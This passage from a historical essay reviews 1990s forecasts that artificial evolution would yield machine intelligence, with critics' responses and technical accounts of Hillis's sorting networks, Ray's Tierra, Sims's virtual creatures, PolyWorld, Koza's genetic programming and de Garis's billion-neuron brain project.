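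Kelly recognized the main difficulty, which was that nature runs an enormous number of trials at once. He told Ray that there was "simply not enough time" to match it. Ray said he shared the worry, but replied that his creatures' generations lasted a fraction of a second and that he could raise the mutation rate. However, most mutations damage a program, so a higher rate also does more damage. In a later chapter, *Postdarwinism*, Kelly concluded that artificial evolution would need either immense periods of time or whatever further creative mechanisms natural evolution might have.

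Kelly also reported an exchange that remains relevant, in which a student asked the theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman how someone breeding a system could be sure that it would not develop unwanted traits. "You can't," Kauffman replied. Kelly concluded that people who use evolution trade control for power, and he recommended the trade.

Engineering was still the dominant approach at the end of the 1990s. Toffoli (1999) wrote in *What you always wanted to know about genetic algorithms* that genetic algorithms had played "only a modest role as design tools in science and engineering".

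### Forecasts that rested on other routes

The roboticist Hans Moravec's *Mind Children* (1988) strongly influenced the forecasts of the 1990s. According to Hayles, Moravec argued that intelligent machines were about to replace humans as the dominant form of life. To make this more plausible, he borrowed the chemist Graham Cairns-Smith's hypothesis that the first replicators on Earth were silicon crystals, which protein-based life later displaced. Computers would then mark a return to silicon. Hayles notes that the hypothesis has been largely discredited. It is also an analogy about one kind of life replacing another, with no method for building the replacement. Moravec based his dates on trends in computing power.

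Vinge's essay is even clearer on this point. The version that Vinge (1993) published as *Technological Singularity* lists four ways in which greater-than-human intelligence might arise:

- Computers might become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- Large computer networks and their users might "wake up" together.
- Links between people and computers might become so close that the users count as superhuman.
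- Biologists might improve the human intellect directly.

The list does not include evolved programs. Someone could evolve the superhuman computer in the first item, but Vinge did not suggest this, and he thought amplifying human intelligence was probably easier than pure AI. He mentioned Karl Sims's work with artificial evolution only as an example of people and computers making art together. He discussed natural selection mainly as a slow process. Animals adapt no faster than selection allows, he wrote, while people can try things out in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such trials even faster would bring an equally great change.

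Vinge was unusually exact about dates. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that for thirty years AI enthusiasts had been promising results within thirty years, so Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He added that he could be wrong if single neurons did far more computing than most people believed, because computers might then be ten billion times too weak. In that case, hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the design work, and the runaway would never begin.

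The historian George Dyson came closer to an evolutionary forecast in *Darwin Among the Machines* (1997), where he suggested that intelligence was evolving across the world's computer networks, with people as part of the system. He was speculating, and gave no timetable or experimental evidence.

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor known for machines that read print aloud, gave the most specific dates. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he expected a $1,000 computer to match the brain's speed and memory by about 2020, and machines to pass Turing's imitation game routinely by 2029. Genetic algorithms were one ingredient, along with neural networks and recursive search, but he thought the best model for an artificial brain was a real one, which engineers could scan and copy. He counted speed as part of intelligence, and evolution is so slow that he put its IQ only slightly above zero. Yet evolution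 had produced something far more intelligent than itself, and he took this as a precedent that people might follow.

Kurzweil and Hillis both argued that the history of life and technology was speeding up. Hillis noted that life's first great step took a billion years and the next a hundred million, while major changes now took decades. Such timelines depend heavily on who chooses the milestones. People know recent events in much finer detail than ancient ones, so the milestones they choose tend to cluster near the present whether or not change is accelerating.

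| Forecaster | Expected route | Date | Main evidence | How firmly held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Langton, from 1987 | Synthetic life in computers and other media | None for superhuman minds | Analogy with synthetic chemistry | Sure that programs could be alive |
| Moravec, 1988 | Computers and robots as powerful as the brain | Hardware parity within decades | Growth of computing power | Confident |
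| Farmer and Belin, 1990 | Organisms that people, then the organisms themselves, redesign | Artificial life by about 2050; none for superintelligence | Growth of computing power, viruses, simple simulations | Conditional on a few breakthroughs |
| Vinge, 1993 | AI, networks, human-computer links or biology | 2005 to 2030 | Growth of computing power | Confident, but described how it could fail |
| Kelly, 1994 | Evolved software | About 2200 for artificial adaptation to organise society | Small evolved programs, failures of large software | Confident of the direction, worried about time |
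| Hillis, 1996 | Evolution on parallel computers | "In our lifetimes" | Evolved sorting programs | Hopeful; evolution "may" work |
| Dyson, 1997 | Intelligence evolving across networks | None | History and analogy | Speculative |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | Brain scanning, neural networks, genetic algorithms | Human-level machines by 2029 | Growth of computing power | Very firm |

Only Hillis forecast that evolved programs would produce a thinking machine within a lifetime, and he hedged. The firm dates came from people extrapolating a hardware trend, often the same one. Farmer and Belin cited Moravec for their projection. Vinge reported that most participants in a 1992 workshop at Hillis's company accepted Moravec's estimate that hardware parity was ten to forty years away. Where these forecasts agree on the decades around 2025, they are therefore weaker evidence than they would be if each author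 had worked independently.

Muehlhauser, who was advising the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, found the same thing on a larger scale when he looked at a collection of 65 published forecasts of human-level AI. He found that few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect after about 1973, in part because they had learned from the failed optimism of the 1960s. The collection held only three forecasts from 1971 to 1992, two by Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. All three extrapolated trends in computing power.

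Another 18 of the 65 came from what Muehlhauser called a tight-knit group of futurists that emerged in the 1990s. They discussed the singularity on mailing lists such as Extropy Chat and SL4, or corresponded with people who did, so their forecasts were not independent. Muehlhauser also warned that the sample could be badly biased. The people who assembled it worked with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which a member of the same group had co-founded, and they may have collected the forecasts that were easiest for them to find. He didn't sort the forecasts by technical route, so his study doesn't show how many of the futurists expected AI to come through evolution.

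### Critics at the time

Horgan visited the Santa Fe Institute, the centre in New Mexico where Langton and Kauffman worked, for *Scientific American* in 1995. The best-known criticism in his article came from John Maynard Smith, a British biologist who had pioneered the use of mathematics in studying evolution and had twice spent a week at the institute. Maynard Smith called artificial life "basically a fact-free science" and said that on his last visit he was the only person to mention a fact, which the others seemed to consider bad taste. Jack Cowan, a mathematical biologist who had helped to found the institute, complained of a "reminiscence syndrome". He said researchers noticed that a simulation looked like something in nature and at once treated it as a model of that thing, when the likeness was usually accidental.

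Horgan thought the whole field rested on a bad argument, which was that simple rules must underlie the world because the world contains complicated patterns and simple rules produce complicated patterns in computers. He believed that the philosopher Naomi Oreskes and her colleagues had refuted this by arguing that nobody can verify a numerical model of a natural system, because knowledge of such systems is always incomplete. But their point applies equally to models that nearly everyone finds useful, so it is more a reason for caution than a refutation. The field's argument fails for a simpler reason, that similar patterns can have different causes.

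Horgan's article, built from interviews, can show that respected insiders had doubts but not how common those doubts were. Horgan plainly enjoyed the quarrel, but he printed replies. The economist Brian Arthur blamed journalists for 90% of the exaggeration. Kauffman partly agreed with Maynard Smith, his former teacher, saying that he could not always tell where talk about the world ended and "really neat computer games" began. Langton suggested that science might become more like poetry. He argued more persuasively elsewhere that if digital organisms are themselves alive, they are facts for biologists to study and don't have to resemble anything in nature.

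Maynard Smith's complaint weakens artificial life as biology more than it weakens Hillis's plan, because an engineer who evolves a good sorting program has succeeded whether or not the process resembles anything in nature. But the complaint does bear on the forecasts. People who expected programs to repeat the rise of intelligence were assuming that digital and natural evolution are alike in the ways that matter, and a resemblance on a screen is poor evidence for that.

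Melanie Mitchell, who by then directed a research programme at Santa Fe, addressed the forecasts more directly in a review of Kelly's book (Mitchell 1995). She strongly believed that methods inspired by biology were the future of computing, but she worried about an "almost religious faith in evolution" as the saviour of artificial intelligence. AI had already suffered once when people promised thinking machines in ten years and then gave up in disappointment. She called evolutionary methods "promising but not proven" and said it would take time and hard work to find out what they could do. This seems to me the fairest verdict of the time, and Mitchell had every professional reason to be generous.

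### Later scholarship

Hayles studied the stories artificial-life researchers told about their work. The Tierra program produced bar graphs counting programs of each length, but a Santa Fe Institute video about it shows lightning flickering over a landscape, ant-like creatures multiplying, and a death's head culling them. Hayles argues that such images, and words such as "parasite" and "ancestor", do much to persuade people that the programs are alive. At least one researcher conceded something similar, telling an interviewer that life was "in the eye of the beholder".

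Hayles also objects to how the larger forecasts frame the question. If people and computers are both essentially information processors, and the better processor wins, the outcome is settled before anyone looks at a real machine. She replies that human minds depend on having bodies. Close reading of this kind can expose an undefended assumption that an argument needs, but it can't determine whether an evolving population of programs would become intelligent.

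The anthropologist Stefan Helmreich spent several months at the institute and interviewed Langton, Ray, Holland and others. According to Hayles's account of his findings, many of them thought of a "world" as a closed, complete system in which simple low-level laws support everything else. Several believed that the real world was fundamentally mathematical, and others that it consisted of information. These views help explain their confidence, since someone who thinks that nature is already a kind of computation will see little difference between evolution on Earth and evolution in a machine. Fieldwork is good evidence of what a small community believed and took for granted, but it can't establish whether those beliefs were true.

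Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, compared the predictions of Moravec and Kurzweil with ancient Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world. He calls the modern movement "Apocalyptic AI". *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism* (Geraci and Robinson, 2019) summarises the similarities. Both divide the world in two, which in the AI version means mind and body or machine and biology. In both, people feel trapped on the wrong side, by slow learning and mortal bodies. Both predict a glorious new world that the faithful will enter in transformed bodies or, in the AI version, as minds uploaded into machines.

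The parallels are close enough to suggest where the story got its shape and why it appealed to people. But they aren't evidence about computing power or search methods, and a forecast that resembles the Book of Revelation could still come true. Geraci also wrote mainly about writers who relied on hardware and uploading. Geraci and Robinson mention Vinge only as a minor contributor, along with Hugo de Garis, who had tried to evolve an artificial brain. In the same symposium, Syed Mustafa Ali criticised Geraci's analysis for leaving out the history and politics of race and colonialism.

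## What the evolving programs of the 1990s did

The forecasters could point to working programs. Hillis had evolved procedures for sorting numbers, parasitic programs had emerged in a simulation on Ray's laptop, and Karl Sims had a video of simulated swimming creatures that nobody had designed. In each case a person had also supplied a good deal before evolution began, and how much they supplied affects what we can conclude from the results about evolving a mind.

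### Hillis's sorting networks

A sorting network is a fixed list of comparisons that puts numbers in order. Each comparison takes the numbers in two positions and swaps them if they are in the wrong order. A network for four numbers needs five comparisons: positions 1 and 2, 3 and 4, 1 and 3, 2 and 4, and finally 2 and 3. If it starts with 4 2 3 1, it produces 2 4 3 1, then 2 4 1 3, 1 4 2 3, 1 3 2 4 and 1 2 3 4.

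Engineers want sorting networks to use as few comparisons as possible. *Co-Evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure* (Hillis, 1990) recounts how the record for sixteen numbers fell. In 1962 Bose and Nelson found a network with 65 comparisons and conjectured that it was the best possible. Others got down to 63 in 1964 and 62 in 1969. Later in 1969 Green found one with 60, which was still the record when Hillis tried to evolve a network.

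Hillis scored each network by the share of test lists it sorted correctly. A network that sorts every list of 0s and 1s will sort any list, so 65,536 tests are enough to check a sixteen-number network completely. If the four-number network above loses its last comparison, it still sorts twelve of the sixteen possible lists of 0s and 1s, so it would score 75%.

Hillis used a population of 65,536 networks, the number of processors in his Connection Machine. Each network had between 60 and 120 comparisons. Mutations changed which positions a comparison applied to, and recombination joined parts of two networks. In each generation the better half of the population bred, usually with near neighbours on a grid. After up to 5,000 generations, the best network had 65 comparisons, which only matched Bose and Nelson's network.

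Hillis found two causes. The population settled on a fairly good network and could not improve it without first making it worse. Also, most of the tests had become so easy that they no longer separated better networks from worse ones. In the four-number example, the flawed network passes twelve of the sixteen tests.

Hillis therefore let the tests evolve too. He added a second population, which he called parasites, each a set of 10 to 20 lists. A parasite scored a point for every list that the network at the same place on the grid failed to sort. If many networks shared a flaw, parasites that exposed it multiplied, and those networks lost their advantage. Runs had tended to get stuck after a few hundred generations, but with parasites they kept changing after tens of thousands. They also took less computation, because each network faced only a few tests at a time. The best network had 61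 comparisons, one more than Green's.

Hillis gave every network in this experiment the same first 32 comparisons because most of the best known designs began with them, although he later spoke of starting from random programs. With those 32 supplied, evolution had to find about 29 of the 61 comparisons. The supplied comparisons also do much of the sorting. In Green's network, the first 32 reduce the 65,536 possible lists of 0s and 1s to 168 patterns, 17 of which are already in order.

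Finding the remaining 28 comparisons was still hard. With 120 possible pairs of positions for each comparison, there are about 10⁵⁸ possible sequences. Selection must have steered the search past nearly all of them, which Friedberg's machine had failed to do. In 1995 Hugues Juillé, a computer scientist at Brandeis University, used an evolutionary search to find a network that sorts thirteen numbers with 45 comparisons, one fewer than the best human design.

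### Ray's Tierra

Ray gave his programs no problem to solve. His first difficulty was that mutation easily breaks ordinary machine code. According to the journalist Steven Levy's *Artificial Life* (1992), Langton and Farmer told him that getting evolution to work would take years. They also persuaded him to run his organisms on a simulated computer inside a real one, so that they could not escape and spread like viruses. Because the computer was simulated, Ray could design a machine code for it that could survive mutation.

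Ray made two changes, both with molecular biology in mind. The first was a very small instruction set. Most machine languages attach numbers to their instructions, such as quantities and memory addresses. Counting each combination separately, Ray calculated that one language with only ten basic operations had about 10¹¹ different instructions. Tierra had 32, roughly as many as the twenty amino acids from which cells build proteins, and its programs contained no numbers. To make the number 4, a program set a register (a small store inside the processor) to zero, flipped the last bit to get 1, and doubled the result twice.

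The second change was addressing by template. An ordinary jump instruction gives the exact address of its destination, so it fails if the code there moves. In Tierra, the jump is followed by a short pattern built from two kinds of instruction that do nothing, called 0 and 1. The system searches outward in both directions for the nearest complementary pattern, so a jump followed by 0001 goes to the nearest 1110. Ray compared this to the way one protein finds another by its shape. The search can continue past the edge of the organism, and the parasites depended on this.

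The organisms lived in a memory of 60,000 instructions, which Ray called the soup. Each organism could write only in its own block or in a second block set aside for its offspring, but it could read and run any organism's code. A routine called the slicer gave each organism a turn on the processor. Once the soup was about 80% full, a routine called the reaper began killing organisms from the top of a queue. Newborns joined the queue at the bottom, and organisms that made errors moved up faster. Besides the random bit flips, instructions occasionally misfired.

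Ray wrote the first organism, the ancestor, by hand. *The Tierran Ancestor* (Ray, 1995) describes its 80 instructions, 48 of which served only as patterns. The ancestor found its beginning, marked by the pattern 1111, and its end, marked by 1110, and subtracted to get its length. It then reserved a block of memory that size and called its copy procedure, marked by 1100, which copied the program one instruction at a time. After that it divided, giving the daughter its own processor, and reserved another block. The first copy took 839 steps, and each later one took 813.

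Ray had written the ancestor only to test the simulator, and he first ran it on his laptop one night in January 1990. Organisms of 79 instructions, slightly shorter than the ancestor, soon overtook it. Then a population of organisms with only 45 instructions appeared, too short to contain the copy procedure.

A single bit flip can produce such an organism. If it changes the mark on the ancestor's copy procedure from 1100 to 1110, the mutant mistakes that mark for its own end. It measures itself as 45 instructions long and copies only that much into its daughter. The daughter reproduces as follows:

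1. It finds its two end marks, calculates its length as 45, and reserves a block of 45 instructions.
2. It calls for the pattern 1100, which its own code lacks. The search continues into the surrounding memory, usually for up to 200 to 400 instructions, and finds the copy procedure of an 80-instruction neighbour.
3. The parasite's processor runs the neighbour's code. That code copies whatever the processor's registers point to, and they hold the parasite's position and length, so it copies the parasite.
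4. After 45 instructions the procedure ends, and the processor returns to the parasite's own code. The parasite divides, reserves another block, and repeats the cycle from the second step.

The host loses nothing directly, but it now has a faster competitor. The ancestor's copying loop takes ten steps for each instruction it copies, and the remaining work adds about a dozen. A parasite has fewer instructions to copy, so it needs 463 steps for each later copy, compared with the ancestor's 813. Ray (1996), in *Parasites*, describes this as almost twice as fast.

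The parasite's advantage depends on how the slicer divides time among organisms. The parasite benefits fully if every organism gets the same amount. If time is proportional to length, the host gets 80 steps for every 45 the parasite gets, and the two reproduce at almost the same speed. Ray studied the ecology in detail only under settings that favoured small organisms. Even then, parasites could not take over completely, because they failed to reproduce once hosts became scarce. The two populations rose and fell in turn, as predators and prey do.

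Further adaptations followed:

| Length in instructions | Organism | How it reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | Ancestor | Copied itself |
| 45 | Parasite | Used a neighbour's copy procedure |
| 79 | Immune host | Copied itself and resisted the 45-instruction parasite |
| 51 | Later parasite | Lived off the immune host |
| 80 | Hyper-parasite | Copied itself and took over parasites' processors |
| 61 | Social hyper-parasite | Needed a similar neighbour to pass control back to it |
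| 27 | Cheater | Sat between social organisms and captured the processor as it passed |

The hyper-parasite was the most elaborate of these. When a parasite used the hyper-parasite's copy procedure, the hyper-parasite kept the parasite's processor and reset its registers, so that the processor made copies of the hyper-parasite from then on.

How immunity worked is less clear. Ray showed that one 79-instruction strain eliminated the original parasite, but he did not explain how. Levy writes that immune hosts stopped posting their size and location, which made parasites lose track of their own. According to Levy, this required the hosts to examine themselves more, which made them longer. But the strain Ray tested was one instruction shorter than the ancestor, so Levy may have been describing a different strain, or the hyper-parasite, which examined itself again after each copy.

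Evolution also made the copying much more efficient. In *Evolutionary Optimization* (Ray, 1995), the smallest self-copying organism has 22 instructions and needs 146 steps to make its first copy, compared with 839 for the ancestor. Other runs stalled at 27 or 30 instructions, however long they continued. These populations were stuck in the same way as Hillis's networks before he added parasites.

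One organism became faster by making its code more complicated. After fifteen billion steps, a 36-instruction descendant was copying three instructions on each pass through its loop, which saved time on checking and jumping. Programmers call this unrolling the loop. The organism also reserved 72 instructions of space, twice what it needed, which doubled its share of the processor because the slicer in that run allocated time according to the size of an organism's block.

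Ray concluded that it was "rather easy to create life". Tierra did produce interactions that he had not programmed, but he had supplied self-copying, the one ability every organism needed, and had let organisms run one another's code. A single bit flip was enough to produce the first parasite. The later adaptations were also all ways to copy faster or to exploit another organism's copying, and none did anything that would be useful outside Tierra.

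In long Tierra runs where the slicer favoured neither large nor small organisms, populations of organisms about 80 instructions long lasted for hundreds of millions of steps, then suddenly gave way to organisms of 400 to 800 instructions. A longer program is not necessarily more capable, though, and Ray thought Tierra still fell far short of the Cambrian explosion. He later tried to get closer with a version that ran across a network of computers.

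### Sims's virtual creatures

Sims worked at Hillis's company, Thinking Machines. In work published in 1994, he evolved simulated bodies together with their controllers. Others had already evolved controllers for simulated bodies. One of them, Hugo de Garis, bred neural networks that made stick figures walk, and later planned an artificial brain with a billion neurons.

Each creature grew from instructions in the form of a diagram. Each node specified a rigid block's size, its type of joint and the small network of "neurons" that controlled it. The connections between nodes specified where the blocks attached. If a node connected back to itself, the creature grew a chain of similar blocks. If a body node connected twice to the same leg node, the creature grew two legs, each with its own copy of the controller. One mutation could therefore lengthen every leg or change how they all moved, while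 leaving the creature roughly coordinated.

The neurons were more like small pieces of software than brain cells. Sims provided 23 kinds, including ones that added, compared or remembered signals. Two kinds produced a regular wave, which helped considerably because swimming and crawling need a rhythm that would otherwise have had to evolve. Sims also supplied the simulated physics and the sensors for touch, joint angle and light.

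A typical population had 300 creatures. The program tested each one for perhaps ten seconds of simulated time, kept the best fifth, and filled the other places with their offspring. A run of 100 generations took about three hours on a computer with 32 processors. Sims set four tasks:

- For swimming, he turned off gravity and made the surroundings resist movement like water. Many creatures paddled or wagged a tail, and some evolved into long snakes that moved in waves.
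- For walking, the score was speed over the ground. Creatures shuffled, hopped, crawled like inchworms or rocked themselves forward by waving a limb in the air.
- For jumping, the score was the height of the creature's lowest part. The results were less varied.
- For following, creatures had to approach a light in several different positions. Some did so reliably and even grew steering fins, while others failed when the light was in certain places.

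A fitness function rewards whatever it measures, which may not be what its designer intended. A tall creature could gain speed by falling over, so Sims let each walker collapse and come to rest before the test began. He also found that creatures would exploit any error in the simulated physics that gave them free energy. His web page, *Evolved Virtual Creatures* (Sims), links to a video of outtakes that shows creatures cheating in unexpected ways.

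In a second experiment, pairs of creatures competed for a cube. If a creature ended up at distance *a* from the cube and its opponent at distance *b*, its score was 1 + (*b* − *a*)/(*a* + *b*). A creature one unit away whose opponent was three units away scored 1.5, and the opponent scored 0.5. A creature could therefore gain by reaching the cube or by keeping its opponent away from it. Some stretched out an arm towards the cube, and others blocked or pushed the opponent. Sims got the most interesting results when every creature faced the previous generation's champion. He had to rely on his own judgment because the scores always averaged 1 and so could not show whether the population was improving.

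Sims thought that a truly intelligent controller might be too complicated for people to understand, and that evolution could be a practical way to produce one. His creatures show how quickly evolution can find solutions when its building blocks suit the task. A hundred generations of 300 creatures required at most about 30,000 tests. But each run produced one simple skill, and a creature selected for swimming was under no pressure to do anything else. Sims did move a swimming snake onto land and evolve it to crawl, so one result could serve as the starting point for another, but he did not show that such steps could continue for long.

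### Yaeger's PolyWorld

Larry Yaeger of Apple Computer built a simulated world called PolyWorld. He gives three aims for it in *Computational Genetics, Physiology, Metabolism, Neural Systems, Learning, Vision, and Behavior or PolyWorld*. He wanted to see whether complex survival strategies would emerge without anyone programming them, to make artificial life as close as possible to real life, and to begin exploring artificial life "as a path toward Artificial Intelligence" by evolving nervous systems in an ecology, as nature had.

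PolyWorld was a flat plain with food growing on it and sometimes a few barriers. Each organism's neural network received a strip of coloured pixels showing the world from the organism's point of view. The network controlled a fixed set of actions: eating, mating, fighting, moving forward, turning, adjusting the field of view, and brightening part of the body. Every action used energy, as did the network's activity. An organism could regain energy by eating plants or by killing another organism and eating the body.

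The genes set an organism's size, strength, top speed and lifespan, and how many groups of neurons it had and how densely they were connected. They did not set the strength of each connection, so a short genome could describe a fairly large network. The networks learned during life by Hebb's rule, under which a connection grows stronger when the neurons at its two ends are active together, but an organism could not inherit what its parents had learned.

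Yaeger wanted survival to be the only test of fitness, but random organisms often died out before they could reproduce. He therefore began with a temporary scoring system that rewarded eating, mating, moving, living a full lifespan and having energy left at death. If the population fell too low, the program could add another random organism or breed from the highest scorers. The scores had no further effect once a population could sustain itself through births, which some populations did from the start and others never achieved.

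Several successful strategies were very simple. One population ran straight ahead at full speed, always trying to eat and mate, which worked because its world had no barriers and an organism that left one edge reappeared at the opposite one. Another circled the edge of the world, where it regularly met food and mates. A third hardly moved. Because of an oversight, parents in that version lost no energy when they had offspring, so the organisms stayed together, mated, and ate their young. In later worlds, some organisms slowed down when they reached food, sped up or fought back when attacked, or followed one another.

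Nobody had programmed these responses, and in that sense Yaeger achieved his first aim. But PolyWorld made only a little progress toward AI. The organisms' actions were built in, so evolution only had to shape when they were used, and using them all the time often worked best. A more demanding world might have favored more intelligence, but it would also have needed more computing. Yaeger's largest simulations had just over 300 organisms with up to about 200 neurons each, and each simulated time step took 13 seconds to compute. A generation lasted roughly 100 steps and so took over twenty minutes, while Hillis's computer ran at least 100 generations a minute.

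### Koza's genetic programming

John Koza, who taught at Stanford University, wanted to evolve useful computer programs. In 1985, Nichael Cramer had evolved simple programs represented as trees. Koza developed the idea much further in his book *Genetic Programming* (1992), and argued that a problem-solving method should itself determine the size and shape of the solution.

Each candidate program is a tree, with operations such as addition at the branching points and inputs or constants at the tips. Recombination cuts a branch from each of two parents and swaps them. Koza chose operations that accept any value, including a version of division that returns a number even when the divisor is zero, so every offspring runs and gets a score, however poorly it performs.

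Suppose the aim is to find a formula that matches *x*³ + *x*, given only its values at 1, 2 and 3. In the made-up example below, the parents exchange the parts in brackets.

| Formula | At 1 | At 2 | At 3 | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target values | 2 | 10 | 30 | |
| First parent: [*x* × *x*] + *x* | 2 | 6 | 12 | 22 |
| Second parent: [*x* × *x* × *x*] − 1 | 0 | 7 | 26 | 9 |
| First child: [*x* × *x* × *x*] + *x* | 2 | 10 | 30 | 0 |
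| Second child: [*x* × *x*] − 1 | 0 | 3 | 8 | 31 |

One swap produced a perfect answer by combining a good part from each parent. It also produced a child worse than either parent. This second result is more common, so genetic programming needs large populations. The programmer has to choose the operations, inputs and test cases.

Koza's early problems were mostly exercises of this sort, such as steering a simulated ant along a trail of food. To show that the method could do more, Koza, Forrest Bennett, David Andre and Martin Keane set out a standard in *Genetic Programming III* (1999). A result was "human-competitive" if it met any one of eight conditions. For example, it could match or improve on a patented invention, deserve publication as a new scientific result regardless of how it was produced, or perform competitively against people in a regulated contest. The judgment would therefore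 come from patent offices, journals and competitions rather than from AI researchers.

Many of the successes were electronic circuits. Each tree contained instructions for growing a circuit from a very simple one, for example by adding a component or splitting a wire. A standard engineering program then simulated the circuit. One task was to design a filter that passed frequencies below 1,000 hertz and blocked those above 2,000, and each circuit's score depended on its errors at 101 frequencies. Some runs produced a ladder-shaped design that George Campbell of AT&T had patented in 1917.

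Koza's group also evolved a network that sorts seven numbers with 16 comparisons, two fewer than the network in a 1962 patent. This met the standard for a human-competitive result, which did not require an advance on what people already knew. Robert Floyd and Donald Knuth had reached 16 comparisons by hand in the 1960s.

*Genetic Programming IV*, which Koza and five colleagues published in 2003, counted 36 human-competitive results. Twenty-one infringed earlier patents or duplicated the function of patented inventions, and two were new inventions that the team considered patentable. Both new inventions were controllers, devices that keep a machine or process at a chosen setting, and the United States granted a patent on them in 2005.

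This is much better evidence of practical value than anything from Tierra or PolyWorld. Koza's team also said their results had become more substantial with each of five roughly tenfold increases in computer time over fifteen years, the kind of trend the forecasters needed. But all that extra computing went into designing better individual products. Evolving a good filter did not help a program design a sorting network, and people had to supply new building blocks, a simulator and a score for each new kind of problem.

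### The circuit that became a radio

Simulators limit what evolution can find, because they contain only what their programmers put in. Jon Bird and Paul Layzell of the University of Sussex evolved physical circuits instead, and described a surprising result in *The Evolved Radio and Its Implications for Modelling the Evolution of Novel Sensors* (2002). They were trying to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady, repeating signal. Their circuit board had transistors joined by electronic switches. A genetic algorithm chose which switches to close, and a computer measured what the circuit did.

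Engineers normally use capacitors to set the timing of an oscillator, but Bird and Layzell had not supplied any. Evolution still produced circuits with the right sort of output. The researchers found that one circuit was picking up radio waves from computers in the laboratory and amplifying them instead of generating its own signal. The metal tracks on the circuit board were acting as an aerial.

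The score measured only the circuit's output, so a radio receiver could score well as long as a suitable computer was nearby. The circuit had evolved a sensor that its makers had not designed, whereas the organisms in PolyWorld could never have evolved hearing, because Yaeger's program contained no sound. Bird and Layzell took this as a reason to evolve sensors in physical hardware. But physical circuits have to be tested in real time, which is a drawback for anyone hoping to repeat the history of life quickly.

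## The project to evolve a billion-neuron brain by 2001

Hugo de Garis, who had used software to evolve stick figures that could walk, wanted to evolve circuits in hardware for speed. In 1993 he became head of the Brain Builder Group at ATR, a research laboratory near Kyoto, and set out to build an artificial brain with a billion neurons by 2001. Few other forecasts of the period had a deadline, an employer funding the work and a numerical target that anyone could check.

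The plan grew out of Lizzy, a simulated four-legged creature. In *"CAM-Brain" ATR's Billion Neuron Artificial Brain Project* (1996), de Garis describes evolving a small neural network, or module, for each thing Lizzy did, such as walking straight, turning left or pecking at food. Other modules detected signals from the surroundings and switched the behaviours on and off. Nearly every network he tried to evolve worked. But each new module slowed the simulation on his Macintosh, and the practical limit was about a dozen, so he looked for a machine that could evolve and run thousands of modules.

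### Growing a network from cells

A cellular automaton is a grid of cells, each in one of a limited number of states. At every clock tick, all the cells update at once, each according to its own state and those of its immediate neighbours. De Garis and Korkin (2001), in *An artificial brain*, compare it to a chessboard whose squares change colour. One rule might turn an orange square brown if the square above it is red, the one to the right yellow, the one below blue and the one to the left green. With suitable rules, patterns can travel across the board.

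De Garis used such patterns to grow wiring. Each wire was three cells wide, with a lane down the middle for signals and a sheath on either side. In one of his rules, a cell in state 1 changes to state 5 if the cell to its left is in state 5 and its other three neighbours are in state 2, the sheath state. This moves the 5 one cell to the right.

Some of these moving states were growth signals, which made the trail extend, turn or branch when they reached its end. Some trails became axons, which carry a neuron's output, and others became dendrites, which collect its input. Where an axon ran into a dendrite, the two formed a synapse. Once growth had finished, the same trails carried neural signals. A signal weakened as it travelled along a dendrite, so a synapse far from the neuron had less influence than a near one. These distances replaced the adjustable weights of an ordinary neural network.

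The sequence of growth signals was the chromosome. A genetic algorithm evolved these sequences, scoring the network that grew from each one.

De Garis wrote the rules by hand, and evolution had no effect on them. Trails could collide in so many ways that he grew discouraged, and he restricted growth to a coarse grid to reduce the number of cases. Even so, the two-dimensional version, finished in 1994, took about 11,000 rules. He expected a three-dimensional version, in which trails could pass over one another, to need about 150,000. By April 1996 he had more than 160,000. De Garis and Korkin later gave the number as over 60,000, without explaining the difference.

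The two-dimensional networks did not learn during their lifetimes, but evolution got them to produce a steady output or a regular wave, and to measure the velocity of a line crossing a 16-neuron retina. Evolving the wave took a full day on a workstation.

### A minute for forty neurons

In 1996 de Garis had a CAM-8, a machine from MIT that updated 200 million cells a second. He hoped a machine from the Japanese telephone company NTT would update 100 billion. He wrote that at that speed, 100 candidates could evolve for 100 generations in about a minute.

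The arithmetic is right. He assumed a cube of a million cells, which such a machine would update once every 10 microseconds. Growing and testing a network would take at most about 500 updates, or 5 milliseconds. Testing a hundred candidates in each of a hundred generations would mean 10,000 tests, which would take 50 seconds. Elsewhere in the paper he allowed 1,000 updates for each test, which would double the time.

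De Garis estimated that a million-cell cube holds roughly 40 neurons. A billion neurons would therefore fill 25 million cubes, and evolving the cubes one after another at 50 seconds each would take about 40 years.

His schedule for the full billion was much shorter, at 19 months on ten machines of the kind he expected in 2001, or two months on a hundred. He calculated these figures by taking the time to evolve a population of 10 for 100 generations and scaling it in proportion to the number of neurons. This assumes that a bigger network takes longer to test but doesn't need more tests, so de Garis allowed a thousand tests to evolve a billion-neuron brain, the same number he allowed for a network of four neurons.

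He was also optimistic about the hardware. He expected the speed and density of electronics each to double every two years for eight years, producing a machine 256 times as powerful as the CAM-8. But he was writing in December 1995, with only about six years left. At the same rate, six years would give a factor of 64, which lengthens the 19 months to more than six years.

### The complexity-independence argument

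De Garis thought people could build a brain without understanding it, because of what he called the "complexity independence" of evolutionary algorithms. As long as the fitness score keeps increasing, he wrote, "the internal complexity of the evolving system is irrelevant". Evolution could then produce things too complicated for anyone to design, and he expected this idea to underlie most twenty-first-century technology.

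A genetic algorithm needs only a score, and Hillis's sorting programs had evolved without anyone understanding them. But that score must keep increasing, and a network's complexity affects whether it does. A larger network takes longer to test, may need far more tests, and still needs a score that rewards small improvements. If the number of tests grew with the square of the number of neurons, going from 40 neurons to a billion would multiply the tests by about 600 trillion. De Garis's argument works only if nothing like this happens.

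He did give one reason for optimism. In three dimensions a neuron might have hundreds of synapses, so cutting one would hardly matter, and small changes to the network would make small changes to the score, avoiding the flat landscape Minsky had described. But a mutation in this system changed a growth signal, which could have a much larger effect than cutting a synapse. If an early "turn left" becomes "turn right", everything that grows beyond the turn ends up somewhere else and meets different dendrites.

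In a test he considered crucial, de Garis evolved pairs of neurons to form as many synapses as possible. Doubling the space roughly doubled the number of synapses. This was an encouraging sign that the wiring would have enough room, but a synapse count doesn't measure whether a network can do anything.

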